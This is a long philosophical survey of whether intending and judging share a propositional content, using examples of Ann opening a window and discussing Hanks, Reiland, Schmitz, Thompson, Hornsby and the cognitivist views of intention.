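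Ordering isn't intending, so Hanks's scheme needs an extension before it applies to Ann. The obvious extension is that when she intends to open the window, she combines herself with opening it in the way marked by "!". But this doesn't distinguish intending from wishing, which has the same direction of fit. Either wishing is a further way of combining the parts, or being settled on an action is something more than the combination. A supporter of neutral predication can point out that, even with three kinds of combination, Hanks still has to say what makes an attitude an intention.

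On this account, Ann's judgment and her intention seem to share their parts but not the whole. Reiland thinks they do not even share parts. If thinking of Ann and thinking of opening the window were parts of a judgment, one would have to explain what unites them with the predicating. He concludes that these thoughts are only preconditions for predicating, which has no parts. Judging and intending would then share what a person must have in mind before doing either.

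### What "if" does to a judgment

If joining Ann to opening the window is judging that she opens it, the modus ponens argument is a serious problem for this view, because Ben doesn't judge that Ann has opened the window when he says "if Ann has opened the window". Negation is also a problem, since Ben would seem to contradict himself whenever he denied anything.

Hanks answers that words such as "if", "or" and "not" *cancel* the predications in their scope. Schmitz's *Force, content and the varieties of unity* quotes him as saying that acts of predication in such contexts "do not have their usual requirements and consequences". For example, Ben needn't justify the claim that Ann has opened the window when he says it only after "if". The word "and" cancels nothing, which fits the fact that people assert both halves of a conjunction.

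Reiland objects that cancelling must remove either the predication itself or only the commitment. If it removes the predication, nothing in the if-clause joins Ann to opening the window, and Ben is left with a list of the two. If it removes only the commitment, what remains is enough to join them, and Hanks was wrong to think that joining requires commitment.

Hanks rejects both options. "Cancelled predication is more than predication, not less", he writes. He borrows the idea from Michael Dummett's remarks about actors. An actor who says "The window is open" on stage is doing something more than asserting, because he is acting out an assertion, not merely expressing a thought. Similarly, Ben's if-clause contains a complete predication, and its surroundings change what it counts as.

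Reiland sees two difficulties with the comparison. First, we know that nobody holds an actor to his lines because he is on a stage and isn't speaking for himself, but Hanks doesn't similarly explain why "not" should have this effect. Second, if cancelling really leaves everything in place, then Ben judges that Ann has opened the window while also judging that she hasn't, and we merely agree to overlook it, which is very hard to believe. It would be easier to accept if the predication in the if-clause weren't a judgment at all, but that seems to be Soames's view.

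Schmitz argues that cancellation is either harmful or redundant. If it changed what Ben says after "if", he would be saying something different in the next line, where nothing is cancelled, and so would be equivocating in his modus ponens. If it changes nothing relevant to the inference, which is Hanks's own answer, then it only repeats what the word "if" already conveys. I don't think redundancy would be a fault if "cancellation" were just a label, and Schmitz and Mras report that Hanks doubts that all cancelling contexts have a common nature. But a label doesn't explain how a judgment can occur without anyone judging.

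François Recanati has proposed an explanation based on Hare's later separation of mood from subscription. In "If it rains, close the door!", the second half is an imperative, yet the speaker hasn't unconditionally ordered anyone to close the door. Recanati suggests that "if" removes only the subscription, while the mood, which Hare called *tropic* force, stays and holds the clause together. This avoids Reiland's dilemma, but a mark that makes a thought indicative or imperative even when nobody is committed to anything looks less like an act of judging and more like one of Castañeda's two copulas.

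### Grasping a judgment without making it

Reiland's own solution keeps committed predication but gives up the idea that Ben must perform it inside an if-clause. A judgment such as that Ann opens the window is a *type* of act, which many people can perform. Ben can also *grasp* this type, or have it in mind as an object, without performing it. When he judges that Ann has not opened the window, he grasps the judgment that she has and predicates being untrue of it:

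⊢ ⟨GR(⊢ ⟨Ann, opening the window⟩), being untrue⟩

Here "GR" marks the grasping. Ben makes only one judgment, the negative one, so he doesn't contradict himself. In his modus ponens, he first grasps a judgment and then makes that same judgment, so the inference doesn't equivocate.

Having a proposition as an object differs from having it as a content. Reiland cites Alex Grzankowski's contrast between fearing *that* something is so and fearing the *proposition* that it is so. Ben's fear that Ann has opened the window comes true if she has. If he instead feared the proposition itself, perhaps because thinking about it always gave him a headache, his fear could neither come true nor fail to come true.

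Grasping also requires more than referring to something. A student could learn the name "logicism" and use it to refer to the claim that mathematics reduces to logic, without any idea of what it would be to judge that it does. On Reiland's account, to grasp a judgment, one must think of the acts that make it up in a way that only someone who can perform them can, and understand that the last of these acts predicates the property of the object. So Ben can grasp only judgments that he is able to make.

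Reiland thinks that Hanks needs something like this anyway. In his later work, Hanks says that to call a proposition true, a speaker must single it out, and that the speaker does this by making the judgment. But performing an act doesn't by itself make someone think about that type of act. Ann can pace up and down without thinking about pacing. Some creatures may be able to judge that things are so without being able to think about judgments. If singling out a judgment takes a separate act of grasping, we no longer have a reason to suppose that Ben also makes the judgment, so nothing needs to be cancelled.

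This is a better answer to the modus ponens argument than cancellation, but it weakens the case against a shared content. If Ben can grasp the judgment that Ann opens the window without making that judgment, so can Ann. In forming an intention, she might grasp the judgment and be settled on making it true. Her intention would then involve exactly what Ben judges, but as an object rather than a content. One could reply, using Grzankowski's contrast, that attitudes to a proposition as an object have no conditions of fulfilment. Ann's intention does have them, so grasping couldn't be what gives it its content. But being settled on making the judgment true might supply those conditions, and Reiland's account of grasping doesn't rule that out.

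### Kimhi and Martin on thoughts inside thoughts

In *Thinking and Being* (2018), Irad Kimhi rejects the idea that a thought has a forceless content to which a thinker adds force. He calls what Ben does when he says a sentence after "if" or "not" an *assertoric gesture*. When we show someone how to swim by making the movements on dry land, we display swimming without actually swimming. Likewise, in "Ann has not opened the window", the words "Ann has opened the window" display an assertion without being one. When Ben asserts that she has opened it, his words both display an assertion and are that assertion.

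Martin (2019), in *On Redrawing the Force-Content Distinction*, replies that this brings back what Kimhi meant to reject. People can perform mimetic gestures that aren't part of anything more serious, such as playing air guitar just for fun. If an assertoric gesture is like that, then somebody could perform it by itself, as an act with logical content but no force, which is what Frege thought grasping a thought was. An assertion would also consist of two things, a display and the fact that the display is what it displays. Kimhi does hold that a proposition has no meaning in isolation from the larger propositions in which it can occur. Martin answers that this ought to follow from what a gesture is, but Kimhi has to add it separately.

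The objection seems right about the comparison with swimming, but Kimhi may not need the comparison. He could say that something counts as an assertoric gesture only as part of a larger thought, just as a move counts as castling only in a game of chess. He would then have to explain what the gesture contributes to each sort of larger thought, which is what Martin asks for.

Martin wants to keep the distinction between force and content but redraw it. He finds two claims in Geach's remark that a proposition can occur unasserted. The first is that a proposition can occur unasserted as part of a larger thought that has force, or with a different force, as in a question. Martin accepts this and agrees that the content stays the same. The second is that a proposition can occur with no force at all, even indirectly, and still play the same role as when someone asserts it. Martin rejects this because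 someone who merely entertained a thought and then its negation would not contradict himself. He argues that the conflict between the two thoughts then couldn't come from the acts of thinking them. But he holds that logical relations exist only because of what thinkers commit themselves to.

Martin develops his alternative for the case of negation. When Ben judges that Ann has not opened the window, he presents the thought that she has opened it *in order to reject that thought*. The thought can't have assertoric force, or Ben would contradict himself. It can't have negative force either, because then the negative judgment would contain another negative judgment, and so on without end. Instead, the thought shares indirectly in the force of the whole judgment, which Martin takes to be a special force of rejection. He insists that the judgment is still about the world, since Ben commits himself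 to the world being such that he should reject the thought.

But negation passes Geach's if-clause test, which is a problem for the view that negation is a force. Ben can say "If Ann has not opened the window, the room is stuffy" without rejecting anything. Martin could reply that the rejection in the if-clause shares in the force of the whole conditional, just as the thought inside a rejection shares in the rejection's force. He extends his account to connectives such as "if" in a later book. Without the details of that extension, the answer to the modus ponens objection is only that the if-clause has the same content as the premise but a different role. That is plausible, but someone who believes in neutral contents can agree with it.

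Neither the gestures nor the rejection shows what Ann does when she intends. If force unites a thought, a practical force should unite her intention, and her intention and her judgment could not share a complete thought. But Martin discusses assertion, adding that questions involve commitments too. His argument from contradiction doesn't easily extend to intention, because in the pollen case Ann doesn't contradict herself when she intends to keep the window shut and judges that she will open it.

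### Schmitz on facts and goals

Michael Schmitz does extend the idea to practical thought. He compares "Frank closed the door" with "Close the door, Frank!". They share something like "Frank close the door". If somebody said this, we would have to ask whether he was telling us that the door was closed or telling Frank to close it. So Schmitz would allow that a judgment and an order about Ann share a representation of a *state of affairs*, Ann opening the window, but he denies that this shared element is already true or false.

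A content becomes true or false only when someone takes a position towards it. Schmitz, in *Force, content and the varieties of subject*, applies this to beliefs and intentions as well as to speech. Ann represents her opening the window as a fact when she takes a theoretical position, and as a goal when she takes a practical one. Schmitz asks why an intention should contain something true or false when we never call intentions themselves true or false. But we don't call wondering true or false either, even though what Ben wonders may be true.

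Schmitz's most distinctive claim is that force is part of what people represent. Indicative and imperative mood, and even tone of voice, present the speaker as knowing either what is the case or what to do. As evidence, Schmitz points out that "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds defective, and that "Close the door, but I don't know whether to close it" is defective in much the same way. The speaker doesn't need the concept of knowledge for this. A small child who points at a dog to show it to someone, and then at a biscuit to get it, already has a sense of the difference between these two kinds of knowing.

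This account also gives a reason to exclude from the content Searle's causal condition, which the accidental opening failed to meet. Schmitz objects that if the condition were part of what someone orders, an order and the matching assertion would no longer be about the same state of affairs. He assigns the condition to the practical position instead, because having something as a goal is undertaking to bring it about.

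The claim that the practical position is one of knowing what to do is less convincing. Suppose Ann gives in at three o'clock and deliberately opens the window, while still thinking that she ought to obey her doctor. She intends to open it, but she would hardly claim to know that this is the thing to do. Schmitz leaves open exactly what the position is, and suggests that it may also, or instead, involve wanting to bring something about. That fits Ann better, but a person can want to do something without having settled on doing it.

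Schmitz answers the modus ponens argument by treating "if" as the mark of a *higher-level act*. When Ben says that if Ann has opened the window, the papers are on the floor, he puts the first assertion forward as a condition for the second. This commits him to affirming the second if he affirms the first, and to denying the first if he denies the second, but not yet to either assertion. Schmitz says that force in an if-clause is more like a meeting people are still anticipating than one that has been cancelled. When Ben then asserts that Ann has opened the window, he repeats the if-clause, with its indicative force, and leaves out the "if".

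Schmitz argues that force stays in the if-clause and so affects which premises fit the conditional. "If it rains, the streets will get wet" needs the premise that it does in fact rain, and an order to make it rain doesn't supply that. Similarly, asserting that the door is closed doesn't supply the premise needed for a purely practical conditional such as "To close the door, turn the knob!" This explains why Ann's intention in the swollen-frame case didn't entitle her to conclude that the papers would blow about. But a believer in shared content can explain it too, since intending to make an if-clause true isn't accepting it as true.

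Practical questions are better evidence, because Ann can ask herself either "Will I open the window?" or "Shall I open the window?" Answering "yes" to the first settles what will happen, while answering "yes" to the second settles what to do. Schmitz uses such questions against Hanks, who has a single category of questions and so cannot account for this difference. They matter even more for the dispute about content, because Ann hasn't committed herself by asking either question. The difference between the theoretical and the practical must therefore exist before she judges or decides anything.

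This supports Castañeda at least as much as Schmitz, and it doesn't refute the idea of a shared proposition. A defender of that idea can hold that Ann puts one proposition under two moods and hasn't yet subscribed to either result. The defender and Schmitz would still disagree about the element beneath the moods. Schmitz's state of affairs, like Hare's phrastic, is more than a list, because it already determines which outcomes would make a judgment true or fulfil an intention. Schmitz calls it incomplete because nobody can say anything true or false with it alone. Ann's judgment and intention share a whole proposition if a proposition need only determine which outcomes match it, but only a fragment of one if a proposition must also present those outcomes as the case.

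## The view that intentions are directed at actions, not propositions

On every view so far, Ann's intention connects her, as subject, to opening the window, either neutrally or in some practical way. But the phrase "to open the window" doesn't mention Ann. Taken at face value, it suggests that she simply intends an action, and that nothing in her intention serves as a subject.

### What the infinitive names

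Michael Thompson argued in *Life and Action* (2008) that intending is always intending *to do* something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, he drew on work by Annette Baier from 1970. Hornsby (2016), in *Intending, knowing how, infinitives*, calls the things people intend *acts*, by which she means things to do, such as opening the window, rather than events. If Ann intends at nine to open the window at noon, the event of her opening it has not happened yet and may never happen. But there is already something she intends, and anyone else could intend it too.

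One argument for this view is that when Ann does what she intended, the thing she intended seems to be something she did, and nobody can do a proposition. The argument is less decisive than it looks, because Ben can say "She did exactly what I predicted" even though he predicted a proposition, namely that she would open the window.

Hornsby also compares intending with knowing how. Nobody can intend to digest lunch, apparently because digesting isn't something people know how to do. If people intend the same sorts of things they know how to do, and those are acts, then intentions have acts as their objects. But Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson hold that someone who knows how to open a window knows a fact, namely that a certain way is a way to open it. Hornsby replies that knowing how something can be done isn't the same as knowing how to do it oneself. Her reply seems right, but the comparison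 won't persuade anyone who thinks that knowing how to do it oneself is also knowing a fact.

Campbell's *Propositionalism about intention* places the burden of proof on those who take the content of an intention to be a proposition. Campbell argues from a metaphysical constraint on any account of intention. One constraint that would favour actions is that people must be able to carry out what they intend. Ann can carry out the action of opening the window, but it makes no sense to say that she carries out the proposition that she opens it. A defender of propositions could reply that Ann carries out her intention, not its content, just as she keeps a promise but not what she promised.

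Hornsby thinks many philosophers adopted the propositional view because they wanted a uniform theory of how attitudes cause behaviour. If a belief and an intention produce an action together, and the belief's content is a proposition, it is convenient for the intention's content to be one too. Others write "X" after both "intend" and "believe" without asking what "X" could stand for. Convenience is some reason to prefer a theory, but it doesn't show that the same words can follow both verbs.

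### The unspoken subject

John Broome gives a quick argument for the propositional view. If the person who says "I will open the window" is named Ann, then the object of her intention is that Ann will open the window. Broome assumes that an infinitive and a that-clause can express the same proposition.

In Hornsby's counterexample, a powerful man called Aelfric wants the Chair of the Board to speak to the Regent. He sees a photograph labelled "Chair of the Board" and, not realising that it is of himself, decrees that *that man* shall speak to the Regent. He now intends, of someone who is in fact Aelfric, that he speak to the Regent, but he doesn't intend to speak to the Regent. The case has the same structure as the rota case, with an intention in place of a judgment.

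The usual repair makes the content first-personal. Linguists write the infinitive's unspoken subject as "PRO", as in "Ann intends PRO to open the window". Stanley adds that PRO stands for Ann in the way she thinks of herself when she says "I". Aelfric's decree lacked that first-person element, so he is no longer a counterexample.

Hornsby points out that Aelfric may still not intend to speak to the Regent after learning that the Regent is the Chair, because he may decide that it is out of the question. But this doesn't refute the repair either. People don't automatically intend everything their existing intentions would require in light of a new discovery, and Aelfric may withdraw his decree when he sees whom it concerns.

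Hornsby's grammatical objection is that "PRO to open the window" has a subject but no tensed verb, so it can't be true or false. In "Ann intends that she *open* the window", the that-clause is subjunctive, and Hornsby denies that subjunctive clauses express anything true or false. But the infinitive in "Ann expects to open the window" has no tense either, and what Ann expects can surely be true or false.

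A. W. Price has discussed a middle position, on which the clause in "A intends that he φ" (where "φ" stands for any verb of action) expresses a subjunctive *quasi-proposition*. Such a clause has a subject and a predicate, so intending would still involve predication, but the quasi-proposition would be fulfilled or unfulfilled rather than true or false. Quasi-propositions are close to Castañeda's practitions and raise the same question of whether the mood belongs to the content or to the attitude. "That she open the window" and "that she will open the window" differ in mood, but someone who thinks judging and intending share a proposition can say that the subjunctive just marks Ann's attitude to it.

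It may also be wrong to include the first person in every intention. Matthew Babb has argued that every intention is partly about the agent as "I", and *Impersonal Intentions* responds with two models on which some intentions are not about the agent in this way. If some intentions are impersonal, an unspoken "I" can't be what makes a thought an intention, though it could still be part of the content of "to open the window".

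### Sending a child to school

Hornsby gives the example of a mother who intends that Johnnie go to the local school. The mother isn't the one who will go, so her intention seems to be directed at a state of affairs rather than at anything she will do.

A defender of Thompson's view can recast the mother's intention that Johnnie go there as an intention to *bring it about* that he goes. That seems fair, because if she thought she had no influence over whether he went, she could only hope that he would. Hornsby concludes that intending *to* do something is more basic than intending *that* something happen. Nobody can take an outcome to be in her power unless there are things she can do, so nobody could intend that something happen without being able to intend to do something.

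But the recast intention still contains a that-clause. The mother intends to bring it about *that Johnnie goes to the local school*, and the clause expresses something true or false that Ben could predict. So even if she intends an action, a proposition that someone could judge to be true helps specify that action.

Some philosophers instead treat intending *that* as basic. On this view, Ann's intention to go home is an intention that she will get home by going home. Hornsby objects that "She intends that she pay the bill" suggests that she will somehow see to it that she ends up paying, whereas someone who intends to pay the bill can just pay it. People do hear this difference, but it may come only from the choice of words, since listeners look for a reason when a speaker uses a stiff that-clause where a short infinitive would do.

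### Two players who intend to win

Suppose Ann and Frank are playing chess, and each intends to win. We would naturally say that they intend the same thing. This is literally true if intentions are directed at actions, because both intentions are directed at the same action, winning. If intentions are instead directed at propositions, Ann intends that Ann wins and Frank intends that Frank wins, so they intend different things.

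In another sense, Ann and Frank clearly don't intend the same thing, since only one of them can win. Suppose Ben intends that Ann win, and plans to distract Frank. His intention agrees with Ann's in a way that Frank's doesn't. On the action view, explaining this requires mentioning who has each intention as well as what they intend. The propositional view explains it easily, but then has to explain what Ann and Frank have in common, perhaps that each would put the content as "I win".

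Beliefs raise the same puzzle, because Ann and Frank might each *expect* to win. John Perry followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. Hornsby observes that Perry then shared a state of mind with anyone who thinks that he himself is making a mess, although they do not all believe the same ordinary proposition. She suggests that Perry ascribed a property to himself instead of coming to believe a new proposition. David Lewis went further and treated all belief as ascribing properties to oneself.

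If Lewis was right, judging and intending might share a content that isn't a proposition. When Ann judges that she will open the window, she ascribes to herself the property of being about to open it, and when she intends to open it, she is settled on having that property. Hornsby would resist this, because she denies that acts are properties. A verb, she argues, needs a tense before anyone can predicate it of a subject. She adds that Perry found something out, whereas people form intentions by making up their minds. That contrast is real, but someone who believes in a shared content can treat it as a difference between the attitudes.

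However, this proposal separates Ann's intention from Ben's prediction that she will open the window. Ben doesn't ascribe opening it to himself, so he doesn't predict the very thing she intends. First-person content brings Ann's intention closer to her own judgment, but the argument for a single neutral predication relied on Ben's prediction.

### The half-open window

Ann has pushed the window halfway up, so her intention now concerns something unfinished. Thompson's main argument relies on how people talk about unfinished things.

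"Ann opened the window" and "Ann was opening the window" are both in the past tense, but they differ in *aspect*. The first is *perfective*, and presents the action as complete. The second is *imperfective*, and can be true even if the frame stuck and Ann never got the window open. The English present tense has only the imperfective for a single action of this kind. Ann can say "I am opening the window" to report what she is doing, whereas "I open the window" describes a habit.

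Thompson argued that this leaves no that-clause to replace the infinitive in "I intend to open the window". Speaks (2009), in *Thompson on aspect and the primacy of naive action explanations*, goes through the candidates for "I intend to walk to school". For Ann, the main ones would be these:

- "I intend that I open the window" sounds like a plan to open it regularly.
- "I intend that I am opening the window" sounds as though she doesn't care whether she finishes.
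- "I intend that I will have opened the window" puts the weight on the result, as though it hardly mattered how she came to have done it.

The list omits "I intend that I *will open* the window", which is stiff but describes a single, complete action of Ann's, not a habit or an action she might leave unfinished. A subjunctive verb also avoids the habitual reading of "that I open the window", as in Hornsby's "She intends that she pay the bill", which can be about one bill. Speaks mentions a different exception, "I intend to be taller than Michael Jordan", where the infinitive describes a state and has no contrast of aspect. Thompson conceded that languages mark aspect in different ways, and held that the distinction lies deeper than grammar. If he is right, a shortage of good English paraphrases is weak evidence that no proposition is available.

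Aspect does show that "I am opening the window" is the wrong proposition. It is already true when Ann is halfway through, but she hasn't yet done what she intends, and if the frame sticks she won't. McDowell, in *What is the content of an intention in action?*, proposes that the content is what one would say in expressing the intention, "I am doing such-and-such". If we read that sentence as an ordinary report of something in progress, it can be true before the intention is fulfilled, so it doesn't give the conditions for fulfilling it. To give those conditions, Ann's words would also have to convey what she still has to do. Her prediction "I will open the window" doesn't have this problem, since it isn't true unless she finishes.

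It is also unclear whether Ann has had one intention since nine o'clock. McDowell (2011) explains in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action* that Searle distinguished a *prior intention*, whose object is a future action, from the *intention in action* that the prior intention starts to generate when the time comes. McDowell recommends a different picture, and it seems more natural to say that Ann still has the intention she formed at nine and has now carried out part of it.

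Thompson thought that intending to do something is itself a form of being on the way to doing it. "Ann intends to open the window", "Ann is opening the window" and "Ann opened the window" would then describe different stages of the same action. This fits how people explain actions. Ben can say that Ann is moving the plant because she *intends* to open the window or because she *is opening* it, and the two explanations seem closely related. Thompson's view would also explain why intentions are directed at actions, since what people are on the way to doing is an action.

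However, people can intend things that they haven't begun in any ordinary sense. The Encyclopedia gives the example of intending to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no preparation. Someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route may also take a wrong turn, and it is hard to see how she is then in the process of doing what she intends. In the pollen case, Ann intends *not* to open the window, and she doesn't seem to be gradually completing any action.

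One can hold that intentions are directed at actions without accepting this theory. If an intention is a mental state that guides what it represents, it must represent something an agent can guide, such as opening a window. Intentions would then be limited to actions because of what intentions do. But a propositionalist might reply that the proposition that Ann opens the window also meets this condition, since Ann can guide whether it comes true.

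### Acting under a description

In *Intentions and Intentionality*, Bianchin (2015) argues that belonging to a larger process doesn't make an action intentional, since a tree can lean because it is falling and a missile can turn left because it is going to hit its target. The agent must also represent a goal. He thinks these representations must sometimes be propositional, because people deliberate, and their reasoning depends on how the parts of their thoughts fit together. But a thought can have parts without being a proposition. "To open the window" and "to clean the window" share a part, but neither is true or false.

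Bianchin is right that Ann must represent what she is doing. As she pushes the window up, she also lets in pollen and startles a pigeon, but she may intend only to open the window. She intends what she does *under a description*, and the same movement has other descriptions that she doesn't have in mind. This may seem to bring predication back, because applying a description to something looks like predicating it.

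Before Ann starts, there is no act for her to describe. "Opening the window" specifies what she is to do, and it is what Geach called a predicable, something she could attach to a subject but hasn't. The intention can be hers without her attaching it to herself, just as "butter" on a shopping list doesn't name the shopper, though it is clear who is to buy it. If Ann is deciding whether she or Ben should open the window, she has to think of herself as one of the candidates, but it is less obvious that she must when nobody else is in question.

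Once Ann is halfway through her action, she can describe it. If she thinks "This is opening the window", she predicates something of what she is doing, and she may be wrong, for example if she is pulling the cord of the blind. People often make such judgments to check their progress, but Ann's intention needn't consist of them. McDowell regards intentional action as the exercise of a practical conceptual capacity. This suggests that Ann can use her concept of opening directly in pushing the window and in stopping when it is open, without first judging that her movements fall under that concept.

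Ann still needs the ability to predicate, as the man in the cold room did, even if the proposition "Ann opens the window" is not part of what she intends.

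## The view that one attitude is a form of the other

Some philosophers think that Ann's intention to open the window is a belief that she will open it. If they are right, the content of her intention is a proposition, even though we describe the intention with an infinitive, and she would judge the same proposition true if she predicted that she would open the window. The shared content is then easy to identify, but it is difficult to say how the intention differs from the prediction, since both are beliefs with that content.

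Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* (2018) that Ann's belief that she will open the window is a forecast if she holds it on the evidence, and an intention if she holds it because opening the window seems worthwhile. They call this view *strong cognitivism*. The same fact can be either sort of ground, since Ann may take the stuffiness of the room as a reason to open the window or as a sign that she is about to give in again. On weaker versions of cognitivism, an intention only entails a belief or has one as a part.

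On this view, Ann believes that she will open the window because it would be good to *open the window*, not because it would be good to believe that she will. This sounds like wishful thinking, but Marušić and Schwenkler argue that since it is up to her whether she opens it, there is no independent truth for her belief to match. They take from David Velleman a distinction between accepting something so as to reflect the truth and accepting it so as to create the truth, and they count both as believing. This is very close to the distinction between directions of fit, except that it separates two kinds of belief.

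Ann also foresees that her papers will blow about, and she takes this into account in deciding. Her belief about the papers may then seem to rest on practical reasoning too, although she doesn't intend to scatter them. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that practical reasoning orders things as means and ends. Ann lifts the sash to open the window, and opens the window to get some air. Scattering the papers is neither a means nor an end for her, so her belief about them is only a forecast.

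Velleman distinguished intentions from other beliefs by a motive rather than a special kind of ground. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Intention*, in 1989 he defined intentions as self-fulfilling expectations that arise from a desire for their fulfilment and represent themselves as having both features. People want to know what they are doing, so once Ann expects to open the window, she has a motive to open it. (Some AI designs similarly represent a goal as a prediction that the system acts to make true.) Bratman objected that this desire would give people a motive to fulfil too many of their beliefs. If Ann expects to trip on the rug, her desire to know what she is doing would give her a motive to trip.

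On Kieran Setiya's account, an intention is a belief about what one is doing or will do that can itself guide and motivate action through practical thought. This excludes the belief about the rug, but it doesn't explain why Ann's belief that she will open the window moves her to act in one case and not in another. Schwenkler later went further in *Intention as Belief* (2021), proposing that a strong belief of the right kind already gives a person a tendency to act.

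### What Ann says and what she knows

People usually express an intention by stating what they will do. Ann's statement "I'm going to open the window" is true or false, and sincere statements express beliefs. Marušić and Schwenkler think the simplest explanation is that the intention she expresses is one of her beliefs. Paul Grice noticed that it sounds odd to say "I intend to open it, but I might not". Marušić and Schwenkler compare "I intend to" with "I believe that", which people tend to use when they aren't quite sure. These observations are hard to reconcile, because if "I intend to" already signals doubt, admitting the doubt shouldn't sound odd.

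Donald Davidson resisted the argument in "Intending" (1978), one of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He accepted that in the right circumstances, a man who says "I will do it" represents himself as believing that he will. But he suggested that saying it, rather than intending it, may be what implies the belief. "I promise to do it" can imply the same belief, and nobody concludes that a promise is a belief. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that this would make intentions impossible to express, since anyone who tried would express a related belief instead. That doesn't follow, because one sentence can express two attitudes. For example, "What lovely flowers you've brought me!" expresses both gratitude and a belief about the flowers.

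Roughley, in *Intention, Belief and the Irreducibility Thesis*, also thinks the shared wording proves little. Broome argued that if the same indicative sentence can express either a belief or an intention, then expressing an intention is also expressing a belief. Roughley calls this "much too quick". Velleman pointed out that anyone who hears Ann express her intention to open the window is entitled to expect her to open it. Roughley answers that this entitlement needn't come from the concept of intention. Ben might expect her to open the window just because people usually do what they intend.

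A better argument starts from how people answer questions about their own future. If Ben asks Ann whether she will open the window at noon, she ordinarily thinks about the air and the pollen, not about how often she has opened it before. She answers the question by deciding whether to open it. If this decision were separate from her belief about what she will do, it seems she would also need evidence that her decisions lead to action. She has nothing further to work out if the decision is the belief. The same idea might explain how people know what they are intentionally doing now without observation, as Anscombe held they do.

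Grice objected that this makes decision "licensed wishful thinking". He thought that Ann infers what she will do from the state of her will and what she knows of her abilities. The inference could be so familiar that she never notices making it. His account also allows for a person to decide to do something without believing that she will do it, because she doubts her abilities.

Cognitivists disagree about what entitles Ann to her belief. Velleman thinks she can adopt it without prior evidence if she knows that it will be true and that she will have enough evidence for it once she adopts it. But a man at the edge of a chasm might know that he could leap it if he believed he could, and it is doubtful that this entitles him to the belief. Setiya suggests that knowing how to do something, as Ann knows how to open windows, may exempt a person from the usual demand for evidence. Marušić requires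 only that Ann know it is up to her whether she opens the window.

### Consistent plans

Ann would be irrational to intend to open the window at noon while believing that it will stay shut all day. If her intention is a belief, she is irrational because her beliefs are inconsistent. Marušić and Schwenkler point out that nobody is irrational for imagining rain while believing that it is sunny, because what we imagine doesn't have to be true. They conclude that if intentions must be consistent with beliefs, truth must be the standard for intentions too.

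But there could be another reason for the requirement. Bratman, who thinks people must also be able to combine their intentions into one consistent plan, originally argued that consistency helps people get what they want. A shopping list, for example, is useless if the shop sells nothing on it, but that doesn't make the list false.

Cognitivists can also try to explain why people should intend the necessary means to their ends. Suppose Ann intends to open the window and believes she will open it only if she moves the plant. If she doesn't believe she will move the plant, on the cognitivist view she has missed an obvious consequence of her beliefs. Setiya has defended such an explanation, and Velleman goes further by treating practical reasoning as a kind of theoretical reasoning. Marušić and Schwenkler keep the two kinds of reasoning separate and accept that the requirements on intentions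 may not follow from those on beliefs. This seems wise, because Ann could fill the gap in her beliefs by predicting that she will accidentally knock the plant off the sill, yet she still wouldn't *intend* to move it.

The pollen case is awkward for every version of the view. Ann resolves to keep the window shut but judges that she will open it. If her resolution is a belief that she will keep it shut, she contradicts herself. Marušić and Schwenkler hold that someone who thinks she may give in to temptation has only a weak intention, which they identify with a weak belief. They also hold that forming beliefs about one's own free actions purely on the evidence is what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith. Their position has some plausibility, since Ann's doctor would not be reassured to hear "I intend to keep it shut, but I'm going to open it." But Ben can reasonably conclude from her record that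 she will open it, and it would be strange if she were wrong to agree with him.

Levy, in *Why Cognitivism?* (2018), reviews the arguments from expression, planning and knowledge of one's own actions, and finds none of them compelling.

### Ten carbon copies

Davidson described a man who is trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. The man doesn't know whether his pen is marking the bottom sheets, and he doesn't believe that he is making ten copies. Yet if all ten come out, it seems that he made them intentionally and that he intended to make ten.

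Velleman and Gilbert Harman reply that the man only intends to *try* to make ten copies. On that reading, he would have done everything he intended even if seven came out, because he would still have tried. But he would more likely think he had failed and start again.

Setiya weakens the requirement. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) quotes a passage in which Setiya allows that someone can do a thing intentionally without believing that he is doing it. It is enough if he is more confident that he is doing it than he would otherwise have been, or if he does it by means of other actions about which he has such a belief or such added confidence. The copier meets this weaker requirement because he knows that he is writing. But an increase in confidence is much less than a belief that one will succeed, and it may not even be part of the intention. Roughley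 cites psychological studies which suggest that deciding and planning can affect what people believe about their prospects, and he treats such beliefs as symptoms of intending.

Followers of Thompson say the man knows he *is making* ten copies, even if he isn't sure he will have made them when he stops. This reply helps with actions in progress, but it applies less easily to Ann's belief at nine o'clock about what she will do at noon.

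Marušić and Schwenkler argue that the content of the missing belief includes a condition. On their account, a basketball player who intends to sink a free throw, but knows that he sometimes misses, intends and believes only that he will sink it *provided he doesn't shoot it wrongly*. In the swollen-frame case, Ann would similarly believe that she will open the window if the frame moves. As evidence, they note that a traveller who fears an airline strike won't say outright that she will be in Paris, or book a hotel room that she can't cancel.

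However, if the frame stays shut, Ann's intention has surely failed, because she intended to open the window and didn't. The proposal seems to imply that it hasn't failed, because her conditional belief isn't false. The proposal also gives up some of the common content that made the view attractive. Ben may predict unconditionally that Ann will open the window, whereas under the proposal she intends only that she open it if the frame moves.

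### The bookshop

Bratman's counterexample is about an intention for the future. He intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows that once he is on his bicycle he is likely to go onto automatic pilot and ride past, so he doubts that he will stop. We can't easily say that he believes he will at least try, because he won't try if he forgets.

Marușić and Schwenkler distinguish two versions of the case. If Bratman thinks he may choose to ride straight home, he hasn't completely made up his mind, and his intention is as weak as his belief. If he only fears a lapse of attention, the lapse is like the airline strike, and he intends to stop on condition that no lapse occurs.

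But because he intends to *stop*, his fear of forgetting gives him a reason to tie a note to the handlebars. If he intended only to stop provided he didn't forget, forgetting wouldn't frustrate his intention, and it is unclear why he should try not to forget. Roughley, like Bratman, thinks that intending requires very little belief. For Roughley, a person need only not believe that the action is impossible for him. The cyclist, the copier, and Ann at her swollen window all meet this condition.

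### Judging an action desirable

Davidson also argued that intentions are not beliefs about what one will do, because the reasons for the two differ. Speaks (2009), in *Davidson on pure intending*, gives the example of intending to get up early in order to prepare for a seminar, but believing that he will because his alarm clock is reliable. Marušić and Schwenkler would say this only shows that there are two kinds of belief. Anyone who says this keeps the common content but still has to explain how judging and intending differ, this time as a difference in grounds. Davidson kept the idea that intending is a form of judging and changed what the person judges.

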